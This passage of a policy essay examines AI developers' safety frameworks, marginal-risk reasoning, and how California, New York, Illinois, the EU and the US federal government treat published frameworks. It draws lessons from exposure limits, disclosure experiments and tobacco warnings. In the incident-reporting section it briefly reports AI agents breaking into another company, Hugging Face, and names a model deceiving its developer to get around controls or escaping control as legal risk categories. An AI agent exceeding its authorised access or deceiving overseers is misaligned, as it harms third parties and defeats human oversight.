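But most cases are less clear-cut. Suppose that 100 people a year try to get a popular chatbot to help them with a poisoning. If it refuses, 60 of them switch to a rival chatbot that has no safeguards, and the other 40 give up. If the company dropped its own safeguards because the rival has none, it would help those 40 as well. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about accidents, such as harm to users' mental health, which are likely to become more common as more people use a risky model. They add that someone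 might combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either could do alone.

Releasing a model can increase the overall risk even if the model is no more dangerous than its rivals. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards on any one product, and these chances are independent, five such products give the attacker a 23% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.95^5), although each product is as safe as the others.

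Another problem with the argument is that every company can use it at once. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is zero if none of three companies releases a certain kind of model, 5% if one does, 5.2% if two do and 5.4% if all three do. Each company expects the other two to release, so it calculates that its own model would add only 0.2 percentage points. All three go ahead. Their estimates add up to 0.6 points, but together they have created a risk of 5.4%, and no company's risk assessment accounts for the other 4.8 points.

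Each of the three was right about what the others would do, but the others did it partly because they had reasoned in the same way. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and "unavoidably" implies that those systems would be there anyway. That assumption is fair for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, but much less fair for a model that a competitor has not yet released and might still hold back.

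Anthropic's experience suggests that companies influence one another. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies installed similar filters against biological weapons. If rivals copied those restrictions, they might also have copied a pause, at least a short one, and they might equally copy the decision to drop the pledge. The evidence is limited, because installing filters is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a release, and because Anthropic is judging the effects of its own policy.

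A promise that depends on rivals can help keep standards high once they are high. Suppose two companies that are about to build highly capable models both adopt Anthropic's commitments. If each has strong safeguards and can see that the other does too, neither is allowed to fall behind. But if both have weak safeguards, neither has to delay, and the promises don't restrain them until one company strengthens its safeguards or a regulator makes both do so.

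OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect, because it requires the company to confirm that a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for a situation it thought likely.

### Have companies used these clauses?

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, Anthropic gave up its old pledge before any rival had forced it to choose between keeping the pledge and staying at the frontier.

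thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes with approval that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both the absolute risk from the company's models and the marginal risk given that everyone else exists. Giving both figures does not mean that Anthropic relied on the second to justify a release. On automated research, at least, it may not have needed to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

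Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

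The announcement fits the idea that a company will be more candid about thresholds when crossing them has milder consequences. But Anthropic made the announcement in an amendment to its stock market prospectus, where it had strong legal reasons to be frank with investors, so the new policy may not explain its candour.

It also makes the commitments on competitors much more relevant, since they apply once Anthropic has developed a highly capable model or is about to. One promise to delay requires clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, which would be hard to produce if the leading companies are only a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor close behind could make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic could easily lack that too.

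Even so, at the end of November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safety and security. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Six weeks is a substantial delay when rivals are a few months away, and it counts against the idea that a company will always do the least its rival clause allows.

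Competition may still have limited Anthropic's precautions. The company also decided to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals.

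## What the law makes of a published framework

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027 and 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them. The EU has its own version, enforced by a much stronger regulator. All four regimes let the developer propose how much risk is acceptable, but they differ in what happens if somebody disagrees with the proposal.

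### California's fine for breaking your own rules

California's Senate Bill 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews both before deciding to deploy. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card.

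SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These figures only determine which risks a company has to write about. If a developer estimated that its model had a 1% chance each year of causing such an incident, SB 53 would not forbid the release. The developer would break this law only if its own framework ruled out the release, or if it failed to report the risk honestly.

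The legislature decided which existing sources of information count, though companies might have preferred to decide this themselves. The definition excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that a risk falls outside the law because the information is in a library, but not because a rival's chatbot would provide it. The developer may still compare its model with rivals' in its framework.

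The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and for one with $20 billion it is 0.005%. Fines for several violations could add up to more, although the law does not specify how to count violations.

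Because the fine depends on what the company has promised, the company has a reason to promise little. If its framework says that staff will investigate every alert within 30 minutes, a response after 31 minutes could be a violation, but it is hard to see what would violate a promise to monitor "as appropriate". New York's law requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which may help a little, but California's law does not include those words.

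A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As the law is worded, a company could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 10 March and publish the change on 30 March, though the report that accompanies the model might reveal the change sooner. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law did not require the company to keep that pledge.

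### "May be deployed"

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework in California and as the public summary of its framework for the EU. The company keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where OpenAI's practices "go beyond current legal requirements".

Under the legal document, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. If the residual risk is within acceptable levels, allowing for safety margins, the model "may be deployed under this Frontier Governance Framework". As in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not say what level is acceptable.

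SB 53 makes this rule OpenAI's legal limit in California. If OpenAI released a model after finding its risk unacceptable, the Attorney General could seek a fine for breaking its framework. But if OpenAI found the risk acceptable, it could release the model without breaking the rule, even if the Attorney General thought the risk far too high. The state could still show that OpenAI had skipped tests it promised to run or had misled the public about the results. However, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so OpenAI would not be fined for misleading the public if it made an honest and reasonable mistake about the risk.

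Having two documents may also reduce what the state can enforce. The fine applies when a developer breaks its "own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has said which document that is. If OpenAI broke a stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not broken the law. The argument might fail, because OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and the legal one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves deployments. OpenAI also can't freely misdescribe the Preparedness Framework, because the law bans any misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

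None of this means California has licensed the model. Releasing it was lawful before SB 53, and the phrase "may be deployed" is OpenAI's. But a company can now truthfully say that it released a model in compliance with California's AI safety law, which sounds more like an official judgement than it is.

### The ban that New York removed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul signed on the condition that lawmakers would amend the act, and the amended version of March 2026 omits the ban. It also requires no annual independent audit and gives whistleblowers no special protection.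 The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

A few of the changes made the law stricter. The original defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the new law counts incidents with more than 50. Lawmakers also gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, whereas SB 53 lets a California agency make rules only about which federal incident-reporting requirements can stand in for the state's.

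Under one provision of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer still cannot deploy a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The law would therefore not stop a company that met these requirements from releasing a model it thought might kill thousands.

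New York's removal of the ban is the best evidence so far that published frameworks have displaced a binding limit. The legislature had passed the ban, and its replacement requires a framework whose contents, Cooley says, lawmakers copied from California. But Hochul might have insisted on removing the ban even if California had never passed SB 53. California's own history is evidence against this kind of displacement, because the stricter bill there failed before the state had a disclosure law to replace it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, in 2024, and SB 53 followed a year later.

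It is also unclear how much the ban would have prevented. Someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and a court might well have started with what other developers' frameworks allowed. Even so, someone other than the developer would have made the final decision.

### An auditor in Illinois

Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in early July 2026. The engrossed version, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, uses the same words as California's law for much of what a framework must cover. Its main addition is a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

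Two law firms describe this audit differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to safety audits of frontier models, whereas Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a "compliance audit". A compliance auditor would check whether the company ran the tests and installed the safeguards it had promised, while a safety auditor would also have to judge whether those tests and safeguards were good enough. If Latham & Watkins' description is right, a developer with a very permissive framework could pass every year.

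A compliance audit would still address a serious weakness of the California model. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and it quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

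### The EU can take a model off the market

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, it gives the European Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and publishes summaries where needed. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them, and goes ahead only if it finds the model meets them. So far, this is close to the American approach.

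The Commission has much more power to disagree. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

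The Commission does not approve models before release, so it would usually act afterwards, which is too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

A developer can also offer safeguards during talks with the Commission, which may then make the offer binding and close the case. The developer's own proposal then gives it legal protection, but only because a regulator has examined and accepted the proposal.

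| Regime | What the developer must publish | Who sets the acceptable risk | Can an official stop a release as too risky? | What compliance protects the developer from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Its framework, and a risk summary with each new model | The developer | Not under this law | State fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The developer | Not under this law, but the developer must file a disclosure statement | State fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
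| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Its framework and safety practices | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | No; the Attorney General seeks fines | State fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Summaries where needed; the AI Office gets the full documents | The developer proposes, and the Commission can object | Yes, usually after release | Commission fines and orders, as long as the Commission agrees that the developer has complied |

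### Would compliance help in a lawsuit?

State fines are small compared with what victims might claim. Suppose the families of the 200 people killed in the nerve agent attack on the railway station sued the developer whose model had helped the attackers. They would probably argue that the developer was negligent, meaning it had not taken reasonable care. The developer would answer that it had published a framework and followed it.

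How much this answer helps a company depends on the law. A compliance defence is an argument that the company met a legal or industry standard. It can defeat the claim outright, create a presumption that the company was careful, or merely count as evidence. A safe harbour is a promise in advance that a company meeting certain conditions will not be liable at all, or not for certain kinds of mistake.

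SB 53 contains neither. Its duties add to those in other laws, and it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's act has the same provision. That act creates no private right to sue, so the families could not sue under it, but they could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

California considered giving developers more protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of another bill would have let private organisations certify models as safe. If a model was certified when it injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Victims in negligence cases usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would mainly have given the certificate extra weight.

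Lawmakers dropped the presumption. The version that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent verification organisations, but it does not require developers to hire one. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is the weakest kind of compliance defence, if it is one at all. The law refers only to the fact that an audit took place, so the plaintiff could presumably reply that the auditor had found problems.

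Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CIO Dive doesn't mention any defence or safe harbour for the companies they audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in February, proposed a true safe harbour. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also meet the publication requirement by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or through certain agreements with a federal agency.

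If the station attack counted as a critical harm under that bill, proving that an employee had carelessly left a filter off would not be enough for the families to win. They would have to show that the company was reckless, for example because managers knew the filter was off and ignored it. Publishing the documents would therefore excuse a negligent release, which is exactly what frameworks are accused of doing. The bill is a proposal, not law, but it shows how little drafting it would take to turn a disclosure duty into a defence against negligence claims.

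Frameworks might help a defendant even without such a law. Lawfare, writing about a different statute, on chatbots, explains that what counts as reasonable often depends on common industry practice, which gives companies less incentive to exceed it. If all the major developers use similar thresholds and filters, it will be hard to persuade a judge that one of them should have done more. But courts do not have to accept an industry's habits. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats lacked working radios, even though most of their competitors' boats did too.

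A framework can also help victims in court. A developer that published a threshold for chemical attacks can hardly claim that nobody foresaw one. If it promised a safeguard and failed to install it, the victims' lawyers will cite the promise. Anthropic's commitment to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms could be especially awkward for the company, because it would have acknowledged a high risk in writing and gone ahead.

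In the United States, published frameworks now give companies little legal protection, mainly against penalties that the disclosure laws themselves created. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also offers little protection. A manufacturer can use compliance with legal requirements as a defence only if those requirements made the product defective.

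### Federal reviews with secret criteria

The federal government's approach is nearly the opposite of the states'. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that a group led by the National Security Agency was to design the review and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. By August, about 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished criteria.

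The federal government can also take models offline, which the states cannot do. De Mooy reports that an export control order took Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days that summer. Universities, health systems and banks that had built services on such models learned that the government could shut off a supplier without publishing its criteria or defining how access would be restored. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether following a published framework makes such an order less likely.

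De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some test methods should stay classified. She wants the government to publish what triggers a review, give written reasons, and allow release by default at the deadline unless it can invoke a specific legal power. This default would stop officials from holding a model indefinitely, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model if reviewers missed the deadline and had no legal power to block it.

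A secret review might reassure the public more than a published framework does. De Mooy notes that the government could encourage companies to take part in the 30-day security review by letting them say that their models had completed it. Customers might reasonably infer that the NSA thought a model safe, although they could not find out what the agency had tested or concluded. She adds that, within days of the order, the administration reportedly told the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments.

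In September the government added a public, non-binding agreement. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that Trump and six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company would face no fine for breaking the accord, whereas it could face a small one in California for breaking its own framework.

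### Are weak duties worse than none?

Some critics think laws like SB 53 do harm because they look sufficient. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that weak rules may fail to protect people "while also giving the impression that our rules are sufficient". They count transparency as a half measure, along with bias reduction, ethical principles and more individual control over personal data. They say the technology industry has routinely turned such procedures into box-checking exercises and left harmful business models in place. They would add duties of loyalty and care, a right for individuals to sue, and outright bans on the most dangerous systems.

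They focus mostly on AI in areas such as housing, employment and healthcare, and their evidence comes largely from privacy law, so it applies to catastrophic risks only by analogy. They also call transparency vital, and object mainly to relying on it alone.

In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn of a federal law that imposes basic disclosure and stops the states from going further. In their view, weak regulation that "serves to legitimize the AI industry’s behavior" would be as harmful as no regulation. They cite the example of facial recognition, which many advocates in 2019 wanted to ban police from using. Washington State instead passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that called for optional audits and consultation.

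Their argument is strongest when a weak law blocks a stronger one. A federal disclosure law that overrode state laws could cancel Illinois's audits and stop New York from restoring its ban. Cooley reports that the White House has been urging Congress to override state AI laws. When a weak law doesn't block a stronger one, "as bad as none" seems overstated. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents they could previously have withheld, and makes it illegal to mislead people about them.

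The main defence is that legislators need to learn more before they can write good limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that early rules may entrench bad policies because AI changes so fast, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues do not expect SB 53 to be the last law on the subject, and do not think it should be.

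The study discloses that one of its writers has since moved to the California agency that receives companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These people are close to the institutions they write about, though that isn't a reason to dismiss the argument.

Both sides eventually want more than disclosure, so they disagree mainly about whether a disclosure law makes stronger rules more or less likely. The evidence since SB 53 is mixed. New York weakened its act to match California's, but Illinois took the same model and added a compulsory audit. California passed two more laws on auditing within a year, though neither makes an audit compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well. Legislators could build stricter rules on that consensus,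 or they could go no further than requiring published frameworks.

The defence also depends on the "verify" half, which is still weak in California. SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or inspect a company's safeguards. Its best tool is probably the protection for employees who assess or manage serious risks. If they have reasonable cause, they can report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General even when the company has followed its framework perfectly. This helps an engineer who thinks the company's standard is too low, and so makes it harder for managers to end the argument by pointing to the framework. New York removed its equivalent protection.

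Incident reports are less useful than they sound because California's amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. When an AI agent breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, most categories apply only if the break-in causes death, injury or enormous losses. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues cite unauthorised access to outside databases as one of the dangers that have become real since the law passed, and say that California will have to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

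Companies' incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the information, so readers may learn that safeguards failed but not at which company.

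## What disclosure rules and exposure limits have done in other fields

Governments limited exposure to dangerous substances and made companies disclose risks long before AI safety frameworks existed. The results are some evidence of whether such rules reduce harm or excuse it. The comparison is imperfect because toxic fumes and dirty kitchens hurt people often enough for researchers to count the cases, while AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes from ever happening.

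### Beck's gang of poisoners

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made the most general case against limits. In *Risk Society* (1992), he argues that an official "acceptable level" of a toxin permits companies to emit it up to that level and makes doing so legitimate. "Whoever limits pollution has also concurred in it," he writes. A company that stays below the limit has officially poisoned nobody, whatever its emissions do to people. Beck thinks limits replace the obvious rule, that people should not poison one another, with an argument about how much poison is acceptable.

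Beck also thinks limits fail to do what they are meant to do. Companies can freely use any substance that the regulations leave out, and he considers these "blank spots" the most dangerous part of the rules. Regulators also set limits for one substance at a time, although people absorb many. He compares the result to a gang of poisoners who each assure the judge that they stayed under the acceptable level and should go free. Averages can also hide harm. German parents whose children had croup attacks found that officials had averaged readings from heavily polluted neighbourhoods with readings from wooded ones.

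Safety frameworks have similar problems. OpenAI's has no threshold for explosives, for example, and small risks from several developers could add up to a large one.

But Beck's main argument depends on comparing a limit with no pollution at all. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of a toxin a year, and a new limit forces it down to 40. The law now permits 40 tonnes instead of 100. The limit could have made things worse only by changing what other people did. Perhaps the neighbours would have forced the factory down to 20 tonnes if the limit hadn't reassured them. This is possible, but it needs evidence about how the neighbours would have acted. Beck concedes that limits may prevent the very worst.

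### Workplace limits and the companies that helped to set them

The evidence is better on who sets limits and what companies do with them. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private body despite its name, publishes "threshold limit values" for chemicals in workplace air. According to *But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990), these are conditions that the body's committee believes nearly all workers can face repeatedly without harm. Roach and Rappaport compared the limits with 158 sets of data on exposure and illness and concluded that the limits are not thresholds for harm.

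In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) found that the committee had relied heavily on unpublished company information for 104 of the nearly 600 substances on the list, and on nothing else for 15 of these. Some of this information had arrived by telephone. Castleman and Ziem tried to obtain the documents and found written copies of far less than half. In the 1970s, Dow and DuPont employees who sat with the committee took primary responsibility for reviewing their own employers' products.

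Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, shows what this could lead to. In the mid-1960s the committee proposed cutting the limit from 500 parts per million to 50, largely because of animal tests that a Dow toxicologist had published. Industry representatives told the committee's chairman that 50 might be too low. The same toxicologist suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee put off the change. When Congress passed a workplace safety act in 1970, almost all of the committee's 1968 list became federal law, including the limit of 500. In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and that animals had developed similar tumours at 50 parts per million. The government set a limit of 1 part per million later that year. Manufacturers met it and were soon growing again.

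So the legal limit had been 500 times as high as one the industry could meet. This is good evidence that a lax limit can excuse avoidable harm, and equally good evidence for having limits, since it took a strict one to bring exposures down.

Some companies did not themselves trust the published limits. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who retired from the committee in 1975, complained that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's foremost medical expert, wrote in 1967 that he "would not take the risk" of exposing men to the limits for two lead compounds used in petrol. The committee raised both limits the next year. Egilman and Reinert conclude in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that people knew the asbestos limit was inadequate when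 the committee first proposed it.

The limits also gave manufacturers an argument in court. Castleman and Ziem describe a "TLV defense", in which a company being sued says it expected exposures to stay below the limit and so could not have foreseen harm. This is close to what critics fear from AI frameworks, although companies' use of the defense doesn't mean that it succeeds.

Workers may still have been better off with the limits than without them. Before 1971 no federal rules covered general workplace hazards, so even a bad limit prohibited some exposures that had been legal. The strongest criticism is that a private list became law without anyone checking the evidence behind it. German officials who reviewed their own limits, many of them borrowed from the American list, found that fewer than 10% had sufficient support from animal tests and field experience.

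### Jars of coins

Rules that only require disclosure set no limit, so they can't permit harm in Beck's sense, but they might still change how people behave. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this on a simple conflict of interest.

In the experiment, students estimated the value of jars of coins. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their guesses were to its true value. Before guessing, they received written advice from another student, who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases the estimator saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the advice.

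There were 147 participants and six jars, worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, hidden | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
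| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated, and they exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by about $4 more than those with honest advisers did, but this wasn't enough, because the advice was almost $8 higher.

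Cain and colleagues suggest two explanations. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure may also ease an adviser's conscience, because the estimator has had fair warning. They call this second effect "moral licensing".

It is less certain that disclosure harmed estimators than that it changed the advice. The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice raised their guesses towards the true value. Individual guesses varied more with disclosure, so estimators made larger errors and earned less, but the difference in earnings just missed statistical significance.

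Cain recognised the problem with undervalued jars and described a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they gained from accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict of interest and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. A later direct replication also found that advisers gave more biased advice with disclosure. It found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people they advised, but in the combined results of the original and the replication, disclosure left those people worse off financially.

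Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the setting. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers believed the norm was to put clients first, and increase it where they believed the norm was to look after themselves. The experiments in *Nothing to Declare* found that disclosure could help when advisers were able to avoid the conflict. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of many of the favourable results. They argue that disclosure does best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying, whereas in medicine a biased doctor may be sincere.

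### Does anyone use the information?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider have made the broadest case against mandatory disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011), they blame its failure on the politics that produce the rules, the incentives of the companies that must carry them out and, above all, ordinary people's limited ability to use the information. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of the book he wrote with Schneider, Ben-Shahar says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

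*More Than You Wanted to Know* argues that mandated disclosure fails, and it is plainly right about a lot of small print. Almost nobody reads long terms before installing a game, so requiring another page of them would not protect people. But the book's general conclusion is harder to defend, because some disclosures are short and others help people who never see the original document. The subtitle of *TMI?*, Bubb's review of the book, says that the best design for disclosure "remains TBD".

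Experts don't always use disclosures either. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomised trial in which only some of 838 reviewers at a medical journal received the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. Maderer (2019), in *Study*, reports that the declarations had no effect on the reviewers' recommendations, even when the authors had conflicts to declare. If the reviewers thought a declared conflict was a reason to look harder at a paper's methods, at least some of their recommendations would probably have changed, even if they judged papers only by their methods, as one could argue they should.

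### How cigarette warnings blocked lawsuits

Tobacco is the clearest example of legal cover. Since 1966, federal law has required health warnings on American cigarette packets. In 1969 Congress changed the wording and barred the states from imposing their own smoking-and-health requirements on the advertising or promotion of cigarettes that carried the federal label.

Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since the 1940s, sued several cigarette manufacturers and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family continued the case, which reached the Supreme Court as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* in 1992. The Court decided that some claims for damages counted as a state "requirement", so a smoker could no longer argue that a company's advertising after 1969 should have included more or clearer warnings. Smokers could still sue a company for breaking an express promise about its product, for lying about important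 facts or for conspiring to hide them.

The companies were protected by a sentence that Congress added to the disclosure duty in 1969, not by the warning itself. The original 1965 law had also required a warning, but its clause on state rules was narrower, and the Court found that it did not block claims for damages.

The same distinction matters for AI. California's and New York's disclosure laws don't block negligence claims, but a federal law could require the same documents and include a clause that blocks many such claims. For anyone worried about legal cover, a federal bill's clauses on state law and liability therefore matter more than its list of what a framework must contain.

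### Toxic releases and restaurant grades

The best-known success for disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law that created the inventory requires many American factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but it does not limit the releases. The government publishes the figures for every plant.

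Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Newspapers could name the worst polluters in a county, and residents could take the figures to the plant manager. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost stock market value when the first figures came out in 1989. Many companies seem to have found publication embarrassing, whereas Beck's argument, if it carried over to disclosure, might have predicted that they would treat a published release as an accepted one.

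Some of the reported fall may not be real. Companies estimate their own releases, and can report less by changing how they estimate. A plant that drops below the reporting threshold no longer appears in the figures, though it may still be polluting. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so any real reduction cannot be attributed to disclosure alone. Even so, there is little sign that the inventory made pollution worse.

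Restaurant hygiene grades looked like an equally strong case for a while. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their latest inspection grade in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by an estimated 20%.

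Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reanalysed the data and disputed that the grades had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. They found the same "effect" in other Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading. They add that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so chance can easily look like an effect in a short study. Better study designs avoid this error, but there is too little data for them to detect even a substantial benefit.

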